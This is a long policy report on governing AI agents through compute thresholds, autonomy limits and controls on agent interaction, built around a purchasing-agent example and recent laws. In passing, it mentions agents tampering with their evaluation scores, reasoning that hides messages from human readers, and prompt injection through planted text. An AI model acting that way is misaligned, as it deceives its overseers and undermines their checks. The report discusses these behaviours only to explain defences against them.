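# Governance levers for AI agents: compute, autonomy and interaction between agents

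## What are AI agents, and what does it mean to govern them?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats until the task is done. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, carry out research and handle paperwork. An ordinary chatbot produces text and leaves the reader to decide what to do next, whereas an agent can itself send emails, change databases or spend money, sometimes over dozens of steps that nobody watches. Governing agents means deciding who may build and run them, what they may do unattended, and who is accountable for the results. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed dozens of measures, many of which address the computing power behind agents, how freely agents operate alone, or how they interact with other agents.

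The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and shows that it persists among the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. A system that plans its own work but asks permission at every step fits Anthropic's wording well and OpenAI's poorly, so laws based on the two definitions could cover different products.

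*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, uses a plainer test, under which a system with no loop of planning, acting and observing is not an agent. Engineers can check the software for such a loop, so the test is easier to apply than a judgement about independence. Chess engines and self-driving cars also pass the test, but the current policy debate mostly concerns agents that run on large language models (models trained on vast amounts of text), because those agents can attempt almost any task that can be done on a computer.

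### The loop, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer runs an AI purchasing agent. A manager types an instruction to buy 500 steel bearings of a certain size, delivered by the 20th, for no more than $4,000.

The model first plans to search the list of approved suppliers, ask for prices, compare them and order. It then produces a request to search the supplier database. The search returns three suppliers, one of them out of stock, so the model asks the other two for prices. One quotes $3,300 with delivery on the 24th, and the other quotes $3,700 with delivery on the 18th. The cheaper offer misses the deadline, so the agent orders from the more expensive supplier, reads the confirmation, finds that shipping has brought the total to $3,900, records the purchase and stops. The model worked out each step from the results of the previous one, without a programmer having written a rule for a cheap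 supplier who delivers late.

Three components share this work. The model does the planning, but all it produces is text, including text that requests an action. The harness is the software that runs the loop: it turns the model's request into a real database search or a real order, and passes the result back to the model. The harness can also hold a checkpoint, for instance a pause for the manager's approval before any order above $1,000. The scaffold gives the model its tools and memory, here the supplier database, an email account, the ordering system and notes on past purchases. (In practice people often use "harness" and "scaffold" loosely, and one product may combine them.)

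The manufacturer can change any of these without changing the others. If it adds a payment tool to an agent that previously only compared prices, the agent can now spend money, even though the model is the same. A rule that applies only to the model would not cover this change.

Reid and colleagues say that an agent plans when it produces output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it. Using the word this way does not imply that the agent understands or intends anything.

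### Training compute and inference compute

An agent needs computation to make its underlying model and again every time the model runs. The amount of computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it can perform per second.

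Training compute is the total computation that goes into training a model, the process that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs improve. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it runs. Engineers estimate both with rules of thumb:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

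A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the purchasing agent runs on that model and processes 500,000 tokens while it finds the bearings, the job takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The manufacturer and all other customers together would have to run about 60 million jobs of that size to use as much compute as the training did. The formulas leave out some costs, but the orders of magnitude are about right. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formulas should count only those parameters.

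Training is therefore one very large expense, which a developer bears before anyone uses the model. Inference expenses are small and spread over everyone who runs agents, and they grow with the number of agents and the length of their tasks. Lawmakers have so far focused more on training, and some laws impose duties on developers whose models pass a set amount of training computation, called a compute threshold.

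### Capability, autonomy and agency

Whether an agent is dangerous depends on its capability, autonomy and agency, not just on how good its model is. Capability is what the agent is able to do. Autonomy is how far its makers and users have set it up to act without a person's involvement. Agency, in the sense that matters for governance, is the range of things the agent can affect through its tools.

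*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from agency with two examples. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large numbers of calculations without supervision. An agent with many tools has more agency but less autonomy if it asks its user for feedback before going further. The paper calls the two properties "distinct levers" and argues that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability, so even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

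Giving the purchasing agent a better model raises its capability, removing the $1,000 checkpoint raises its autonomy, and giving it access to the company's bank account raises its agency. The risk comes from the combination. An agent that can only read price lists could run unattended all night and do little harm, but one that also had access to the bank account could empty it in that time.

Capability and autonomy are harder to separate in a business than in theory. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy. For example, a manager who has approved two hundred correct orders in a row will be tempted to stop reading them or to remove the checkpoint. Limiting autonomy also has a drawback, as Reid and colleagues observe, because companies that tightly restrict customer-facing agents give up some of the flexibility that made the agents attractive.

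Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. By that definition, an agent that sought another agent's approval at every step would have low autonomy even if no person saw any of it. Rules meant to preserve human control need a narrower definition that counts only human involvement.

### When agents meet

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not one organisation runs them all. If the supplier uses its own sales agent to answer the manufacturer's enquiry, the two agents form such a system. Agents can also form one without exchanging messages. For example, two copies of the purchasing agent, working for different departments, might both read a shared stock file, find too few bearings and place an order, leaving the company with 500 bearings too many even though each copy did its job correctly.

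Reid and colleagues interviewed selected companies in mid-2026 and found that few connected agents to each other on purpose. The main exception was coding, where commercial agents start helper agents to work on parts of a problem in parallel. But agents could already come into unplanned contact wherever they shared documents, calendars or code, and consumers' own agents had begun to use company services.

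### What agents can do, and who uses them

By late 2026 agents could operate ordinary office software. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra could fill in online forms and update customer records, and reported that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, tasks from its own daily work, none met the standard it sets for employees.

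The gap arises because developers train agents heavily on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as writing code that must pass tests, and agents are strongest on these tasks. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, added tasks that call for judgement to its tests, including one to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

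METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, timed on human experts, that an agent should complete with a given reliability, often 50%. An eight-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent can be left alone. A 50% success rate would be too low to justify letting it place orders unsupervised.

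Use of AI agents is spreading quickly but unevenly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents to a McKinsey survey from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Some individual users also run several agents at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found from OpenAI's usage data that more than 10% of users of Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

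### Why agents strain existing rules

Many rules for software, and many companies' internal procedures, assume that a person reads the output before it has any effect. For example, a loan officer sees a credit score before deciding on a loan. An agent can act before anyone reads its output, so a supplier may have shipped the bearings an agent ordered before a manager opens the log.

Having a person check every step again is possible but takes a lot of time. Suppose the purchasing agent takes 40 actions per job and handles 50 jobs a day. At two minutes per action, checking everything would take about 67 hours of work each day. Checking only the final result is faster, but small errors accumulate before then. If each of the 40 actions has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, the whole job will be right only about 67% of the time. The real figure may be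 higher, because agents observe results as they go and catch some of their own mistakes, or lower, because an early mistake can cause errors in every later step.

Some companies no longer require human review for certain agent actions. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported an August 2026 VentureBeat survey of organisations with autonomous agents. In it, 56% said they let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. The figure in July was 75%, and such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered.

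Sanctions also work poorly on agents. A company can dismiss a careless buyer and a court can order a person to pay damages, but neither threat deters software that may exist only for one task. And a flaw in one agent is present in every copy of it, so a thousand copies may make the same mistake on the same day, which a thousand human buyers would be unlikely to do. Reid and colleagues conclude that an identifiable party should answer for each agent's actions. They also point out that much of the remedy is old. Organisations have long given staff only the permissions they need, had different people request and approve payments, and kept records for auditors, and all of these practices can be applied to agents.

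### Levers, and who can use them

A governance lever is a measure that a government, company or other body can use to change how agents are built, used or held to account. Some levers, such as a cap on order size, prevent a failure, while others, such as a right to cancel an order within a day, limit the damage afterwards. The available levers depend on who is acting and when.

| Who | At what stage | What they could do about the purchasing agent |
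|---|---|---|
| Developer, who builds the model or agent | Training, testing and release | Test whether the agent keeps to a spending limit; make approval of large orders the default |
| Deployer, who puts the agent to use | Set-up and daily running | Choose its tools, cap its spending, keep logs, switch it off |
| Compute provider, who supplies the machines | Training and running | Check the identity of large customers; suspend service after serious misuse |
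| Platform, such as a marketplace or payment service | Whenever the agent connects | Admit only registered agents; block one that misbehaves |
| Standards body | Mostly before deployment | Write a common test, or a common format for identifying agents |
| Regulator | Any stage that the law covers | Require a risk assessment, inspect records, impose fines |
| Court | Usually after a dispute or harm | Rule on whether the order binds the manufacturer, and who bears the loss |

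One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops Codex, and its staff use it. More often, one firm trains the model, a second uses it to build a purchasing agent that it sells as a service, and the manufacturer, which is the agent's principal (the party on whose behalf it acts), switches it on. The manufacturer knows what the agent is for but may not be able to see how the model was trained, while the firm that trained the model can test it thoroughly and still not know that someone has connected it to a bank account.

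## Which levers have been proposed, and how can they be sorted?

Levers can also be sorted by what they are meant to achieve, rather than by who can act on an agent. *AI Agent Governance*, a field guide published in April 2025 by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts them into five such categories: alignment, control, visibility, security and robustness, and societal integration.

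### Five purposes

Alignment measures aim to make an agent behave in line with its principal's values, intentions and interests, and to give people grounds for trusting that it does. For example, a developer can calibrate how much risk an agent takes, so that a financial agent working for a cautious saver avoids volatile shares even while they are rising. Developers can also run alignment evaluations, which put an agent in a test environment and check, for example, whether it tampers with the score it is supposed to earn. A more experimental idea is to have a second model paraphrase the reasoning that some models write out before they act. That reasoning could carry information that human readers miss, and paraphrasing should keep its meaning while removing any hidden message.

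Control measures constrain an agent from outside, so that it stays within set boundaries even if its training has failed. Examples are restricting its tools, shutting it down, and rollback, which would undo an agent's actions much as a bank voids a fraudulent payment. Shutting an agent down in the middle of a task can cause problems. If someone stopped the purchasing agent after it had ordered 500 bearings but before it had recorded the purchase, the manufacturer would not know it had bought them. A good shutdown mechanism therefore lets the agent finish or undo essential steps first.

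Visibility measures let people observe and understand what agents are, what they do and what they can do. One example is the agent identifier, a checkable label that links an agent to facts such as who deployed it and what it is permitted to do. Another is the activity log, which records an agent's inputs and outputs, including its exchanges with other agents.

Security and robustness measures protect agents from attackers and keep them working in bad conditions. A common attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or document and the agent treats it as an instruction. A sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted permissions, limits the damage. Access controls determine who may use an agent. For example, an agent that is good at finding software flaws could go first to the people who defend power grids and hospitals, and to everyone else only after those defenders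 have had time to fix the flaws.

Societal integration covers measures to fit agents into existing social, political and economic systems over the long term. These include liability rules, schemes to give everyone access to agents, and commitment devices, which let agents make promises that others can rely on, for example by placing a payment in escrow.

The categories overlap, as IAPS acknowledges. A sandbox appears under security, but it also controls the agent, since it keeps both planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes from reaching the company's systems. Training agents to obey the law is a form of alignment, yet the guide lists it under societal integration. The purposes can also conflict. For example, detailed logs help investigators but also hold private data that a thief could steal.

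### How many of these are in use?

IAPS found that, as of April 2025, many of these levers had not been developed or used at scale. Researchers in civil society and industry had proposed most of them.

By the end of that year, some of the proposed levers were in ordinary products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, ten showed users a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and nine ran in a sandbox or another isolated environment. Some also asked for approval before risky steps such as logging in or paying.

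Seven of the 30 agents published stable technical details that let websites recognise them, while six used browser labels and network addresses that made them look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

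These figures measure what developers disclosed. The researchers did not test the agents, so an undocumented sandbox would count as missing and a documented stop button might not work. Bain's *Agentic AI governance risk and controls for business leaders*, a consultancy's advice to companies, likewise says that an untested kill switch "is not a control".

Companies that deploy agents have adopted a similar set of levers. According to *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, by the research firm Forrester, most large businesses control their agents' credentials, log the agents' tool use and send high-risk actions to a human approver. Forrester warns that an agent can combine several permitted actions into a result that breaks the rules, and that controls on single actions may not catch this until it is too late.

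This pattern exists partly because software makers supply some levers ready-made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares toolkits for building agents. OpenAI's includes checks on inputs and outputs, tracing, and a formal way for one agent to hand a task to another. Anthropic's includes a permissions system. With either toolkit, the deployer must still add a lineage record, which shows how a result was produced, and a way to reduce permissions when one agent passes work to the next. A company can therefore supervise a single agent with standard parts but must build much of the supervision for a chain of agents itself.

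Official work on identifiers has begun. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on how agents identify themselves and prove what they may do. Two months earlier Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government still had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). There is even less evidence of use for equal-access schemes and for levers that need many organisations to cooperate, such as undoing an agent's transactions across several firms.

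### Sorting by the properties of the agent

A regulator could also start from the agent and ask what kind of supervision it needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents by four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy indicates how much supervision the agent needs, from an occasional review to continuous monitoring with a way to override it.
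- Efficacy is how much the agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people. It indicates how strict the safety requirements should be.
- Goal complexity is how intricate a goal the agent can pursue. It indicates how hard the agent's work is to check. An evaluator can compare a summary with one that a person wrote, but has no such yardstick for a long plan full of trade-offs.
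- Generality is the range of tasks the agent can do. It indicates whether rules for one sector are enough.

Together the four scores form an "agentic profile". The paper works out profiles for four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
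| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The models are old, but the comparison still works. AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, so a rule based on autonomy alone would treat them alike, even though AlphaGo can only affect a game. The Waymo car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. A road authority can write sensible rules for the car, but no single sector's regulator covers everything Claude can do.

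The efficacy score suits physical machines better than software agents. It depends partly on whether an agent works in a simulated, mediated or physical environment. In a mediated environment the agent influences the outside world only through people, and in a physical one it handles objects. A purchasing agent with a payment tool fits neither description, because it spends money without going through a person or handling an object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that Claude can act more directly through calls to other software, but still place it mainly in the mediated environment. They call the scale initial guidance. A regulator applying it to today's agents would have to add a category for direct digital action.

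The same model also gets a different profile when someone gives it new tools or a longer memory, so a regulator would have to repeat the assessment after each significant change. Still, the properties have proved usable in practice. Staufer and colleagues used them as entry criteria for their index, requiring, for example, that an agent could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. Together with criteria for public impact and availability, these reduced 95 candidates to 30.

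A more serious limitation is that a profile describes only one agent at a time. The two copies of the purchasing agent that both reordered bearings would have identical, unremarkable profiles, because the surplus came from both of them ordering. A profile also does not identify a lever. It can show that an agent needs continuous monitoring, but not whether the developer, the deployer or a marketplace should do it.

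### Sorting by the place of intervention

The same safeguard can be applied at different points. To stop the purchasing agent from placing large orders unsupervised, a developer could train the model to ask first. A payment service could refuse any large order that a person hasn't authorised. Or a law could require the agent's screen to show an approval button before every large purchase.

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes system-level levers from infrastructure levers. System-level levers change the model or the software around it. Infrastructure levers, such as identifiers and separate channels for agents, lie outside the agent but shape its dealings with the world. Both work "behind the scenes", so users cannot see them or do much with them. The paper argues that regulators should also use the user interface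 as a lever.

The argument is that regulating an interface also regulates the software beneath it. A stop button is useless unless the harness can halt the agent, so a law that requires a working button also requires the mechanism behind it. Several jurisdictions already take this approach with marketing emails, which must contain a one-click unsubscribe button.

From 22 agent systems, the researchers drew six features that a law could require. Each has a weakness:

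- A visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions helps users catch unsafe behaviour, but only if the displayed reasoning matches what produced the action.
- Controls for interrupting the agent or taking over its work leave open what happens to a step that is already under way.
- A "watch mode" requires the user to supervise while the agent handles, say, a bank account. The user may stop paying attention.
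- Rules that users write themselves, such as when to ask for approval, may be ambiguous, and a malicious rule could switch off a safeguard.
- A memory that users can inspect and correct helps only if the developer does not bury it deep in a settings menu.
- A display of whether the agent's sandbox is intact could reassure users wrongly if it relies on a poor measure.

Feng, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with the features that developers have the least commercial reason to offer. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few tell users whether the agent's sandbox still works.

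Interface levers depend on someone looking at the interface. Staufer and colleagues found six business platforms where agents can start when an email arrives or a database changes, then finish without human involvement. For those agents, an approval button helps only if the software cannot continue until someone presses it. People outside the company cannot see the interface at all, so the supplier that receives the bearing order needs infrastructure, such as an identifier, to learn whom it is dealing with.

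Sorting levers by place shows who has to build each one and who could see it. It is less useful for choosing between them, because a log and a spending cap can be part of the same software but serve different purposes.

### Combining target and function

Proposed levers can be sorted by function. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) divides twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use into monitoring, verification and enforcement. A companion work, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), applies the same division to twenty mechanisms built into hardware. The shared categories let readers compare hardware mechanisms with others that do the same job. Neither work has a separate category for deciding who is responsible for an agent.

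The table below sorts the levers using this report's own scheme. The rows show what a lever acts on, which is compute, autonomy or interaction between agents. The columns show what it does: reveal (give someone information about agents), limit (restrict what agents can do) or assign responsibility (settle who has duties or who bears a loss).

| | Reveal | Limit | Assign responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
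| Compute | Reports on large training runs; records of compute spending per agent | Hard spending caps; suspension of a customer's service; restrictions built into chips | Compute thresholds that place duties on developers; identity checks on compute providers' customers |
| Autonomy | Action logs; visible plans | Approval checkpoints; sandboxes; stop controls | Records of who authorised an agent to do what; liability rules for deployers |
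| Interaction | Agent identifiers; disclosure that a message comes from an AI | Separate channels for agents; reduced permissions at each handoff | Lineage records across handoffs; escrow and other commitment devices |

Most of the levers already in common use are in the autonomy row, under "reveal" and "limit". A company can install an action log or a checkpoint without anyone else's consent. Interaction levers are easy to install only while one organisation runs all the agents, which is the simplest of Reid and colleagues' three tiers of governance. Once a supplier's agent is involved, the two companies need to agree on a common format for identifiers and on who bears which loss.

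### Levers that fit several cells, or none

Identifiers fit every column of the interaction row, because they let a website detect that a visitor is an agent, let a marketplace turn away unregistered agents, and help a court find the deployer. They appear under "reveal" because revealing is all they do on their own. Turning agents away also requires a marketplace willing to refuse business, and holding deployers to account requires a law that makes them liable. A government that introduced only identifiers would have better records of who caused harm but no new way to prevent it or make anyone pay for it.

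Autonomy certificates also belong in more than one column. Feng and colleagues propose them in their work on levels of autonomy, to state the maximum level at which an agent may operate. A customer or another company can learn from the certificate what to expect, and the certificate limits the agent if someone enforces that maximum. The policy engine in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) also combines these two functions. It applies rules to the sequence of actions an agent takes while running, and it can block an action and keep a record.

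Some products also fit more than one row. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform from the chipmaker Nvidia that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring, and covers an agent's identity, authority and access. A buyer would get parts of all three rows. That may be convenient, but the buyer would also depend on one supplier for several safeguards that might otherwise fail independently.

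Alignment training doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It resembles a limit in that a well-trained agent will avoid some actions, but training changes what an agent tends to do, while a limit fixes what it can do, so the two need different tests. An engineer can test a $4,000 spending cap by trying to make the agent spend $4,001. To test whether training has made an agent careful with money, an evaluator has to observe it in many situations and then judge how it will behave in untested ones. Businesses that buy agents from other firms usually cannot do this training themselves, which is one reason their governance concentrates on the software around the agent.

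Schemes for equal access are missing from the table for a different reason. The table covers ways to reveal, limit and assign responsibility for what agents do, while these schemes address who benefits from agents, which would remain a problem even if every agent worked perfectly. A government that used the table as a checklist would overlook them.

Capability has no row of its own either. Training compute partly stands in for it, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The proxy has weakened as developers get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or giving it better tools. Ansari argues that training compute no longer determines capability among the most advanced models.

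### Why the rows are connected

Compute, autonomy and interaction are separate targets for a rule, but an organisation can exchange one for another. If the manufacturer raises the purchasing agent's allowance from 500,000 tokens to 5 million, it could let the agent work ten times as long on a bigger task, such as renegotiating every supply contract. At the same rate, the agent would take about 400 actions instead of 40. If each action still has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are still independent and uncorrected, the chance that the whole job is right falls from about 67% to about 2%.

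Alternatively, the manufacturer could use the same 5 million tokens to run ten agents for the usual time each. No agent would run longer than before, but ten agents form 45 pairs, and in any pair one agent might duplicate or undo the other's work. The same extra computation therefore increases autonomy in the first case and interaction in the second.

So a company can sometimes escape a limit in one row by moving to another. If a rule required human approval after every 40 actions, the manufacturer could avoid approval entirely by dividing the contract work among ten agents that each stopped at 39. A rule that capped the number of agents would push the manufacturer back towards a single agent with a long run.

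A cap on compute would restrict both options. Bain recommends hard spending caps alongside limits on behaviour, partly because agents that call other agents can use a lot of compute. But such a cap is crude, because it applies equally to 5 million tokens used to read old contracts and 5 million used to sign new ones. If the company sets the cap in dollars, it also allows more tokens whenever the price per token falls.

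A better rule would count actions across all the agents that work for one principal on the same task, so that splitting the work among them would not get around the rule. Applying it would require identifiers and lineage records to show which agents those were.

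## Can rules on training a model govern the agents built on it?

Most laws on advanced AI apply to the training of a model, long before anyone turns it into an agent. The argument for starting there comes largely from a 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Outsiders can detect a large training run, because it needs thousands of specialised chips and an enormous power supply. Sellers can withhold chips from a customer, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform. Only a few companies can design and make the most advanced chips, so a government needs the cooperation of only those few.

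A compute threshold also lets developers know before training starts which duties will apply. They can estimate the total compute in advance from the number of parameters and tokens, whereas they can't test a model's capabilities until it exists.

### The thresholds in law

In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most state bills on frontier models (the most capable models of their time) still use that threshold as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU's main threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP.

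| Law | What triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | 10²³ FLOP | Write technical documentation; adopt a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European AI Office | Also evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California's S.B. 53, signed September 2025 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, and developer revenue of at least $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, assess risks, report incidents (usually within 15 days) |
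| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | The same as California's | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours |

Illinois has since approved a similar law, S.B. 315, which also requires developers to use outside evaluators. Legislators in California and New York considered this requirement but dropped it.

Using Epoch AI estimates as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's upper tier would cover all of them, while the Californian and New York laws would cover only the first three.

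The higher threshold may already miss some of the best models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He was referring to single training runs, so whether a law covers a given model depends on how it counts later rounds of training. But a threshold that covers Grok 3 and might not cover a much stronger model from the following year no longer sorts models by how dangerous they could be.

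Gavin Newsom, California's governor, anticipated this problem in 2024 when he vetoed S.B. 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, writing that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous." The EU addresses it by letting its AI Office designate models below the threshold. Drafters in California considered a weaker version, which would have had the attorney general report such risks to the legislature, but abandoned it.

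### Why agents weaken a threshold

The thresholds above measure only what goes into a model, not what happens to it afterwards. Ansari compared the EU, US and UK regimes and found that none attached any obligation to inference. Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging a model they already have. Unlike these methods, heavy use of inference needs no extra training.

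Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much inference can add:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's upper tier, to pre-train a model, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. A user then gives the model 10,000 times the usual inference compute on some task. That is four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so inference adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to the exponent of 24. The total is 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In Ord's rounded version, the model performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. It would match models above both the European and Californian thresholds while staying legally below them.

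The extra inference is expensive for each task but cheap compared with training. If an ordinary job takes 10¹⁷ FLOP, as the bearings order did, the boosted job takes 10²¹. A thousand boosted jobs would take 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of what it would cost to train a 10²⁷ model. Somebody with only a few important tasks, such as finding a way into a particular company's network, could therefore afford a much stronger agent than the training figures suggest. (The same chips would run far fewer copies of such an agent at once.)

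### How far the rule can be trusted

Ord took 0.7 as a midpoint from earlier research in which ten times more inference often helped as much as three to ten times more pre-training, which corresponds to a factor between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5, the model in the example would perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 1 like one trained with 10²⁸. The range shows that inference can move a model past a threshold, but it is too wide to establish by how much, so a regulator could hardly write the formula into law.

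Many techniques for using more inference also reach a plateau, beyond which extra compute adds nothing. Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's generation could make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. But developers have been raising the plateaus quickly. OpenAI showed that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

The gain also depends on the task. Extra inference helps most on tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that would take a person long, methodical work. The model behind the purchasing agent took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the manufacturer let it use ten times as many tokens on the same job, it would count as about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the rule, above the EU's upper threshold. The extra tokens would be wasted on the bearings order, since choosing between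 two quotes takes little thought, but they might help substantially in a search for savings across 400 supply contracts.

Ord sees a serious difficulty with the obvious fix of adding inference to the legal total. A training threshold applies to the model itself, whose total is the same whoever uses it. A combined threshold would depend on use, so the same model could be above it in one office and below it in another. Ord suggests a compromise in which the law would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus models above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them to benefit from heavy inference. That would cover most models sold for agents, but someone would have to decide which training counts, a dispute regulators avoid with a single threshold.

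### Thresholds as a first filter

Ansari reports that the AI researcher Sara Hooker objects to compute thresholds altogether. Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk because much depends on how people use a model. If so, raising or lowering the threshold will not help.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. They argue that it only has to pick out the models worth examining, and that evaluations and monitoring after release can assess the danger. Ansari agrees, calling thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

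The reply works better when the filter flags a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one. Flagging a harmless model makes its developer pay for an unnecessary evaluation, but a dangerous model that is missed is not evaluated at all, so the later stages can't correct the error. A first filter should therefore be set low or let officials add individual models, and the EU's rules do both better than California's. Even a good filter covers only the model, not the tools that a deployer later connects to it.

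### Slowing the frontier

Thresholds attach duties to training but do not stop it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains their reasoning that no company or country can slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories did not yet ask for a slowdown, and Fortune (2026) called the wording "slightly vague". Because the statement asks for the means of making rules to slow development, and not for the rules themselves, it sets no trigger for a slowdown and no requirement that could be checked.

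On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a US law that would include rules on training models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five elements. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry and impose a waiting period.

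The waiting period deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Ord gives an early, narrow example from 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program searched thousands of possible continuations before choosing a move, and so played better than its underlying model could without search. DeepMind trained the model to imitate those better moves, ran the search again with the improved model, and repeated the cycle. If language models can improve themselves in a similar way, the compute spent on running agents also produces better models, and the distinction between inference and training becomes less clear.

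Under Amodei's proposal, developers could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version and postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. During the 14 days, the company may still use the new model for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

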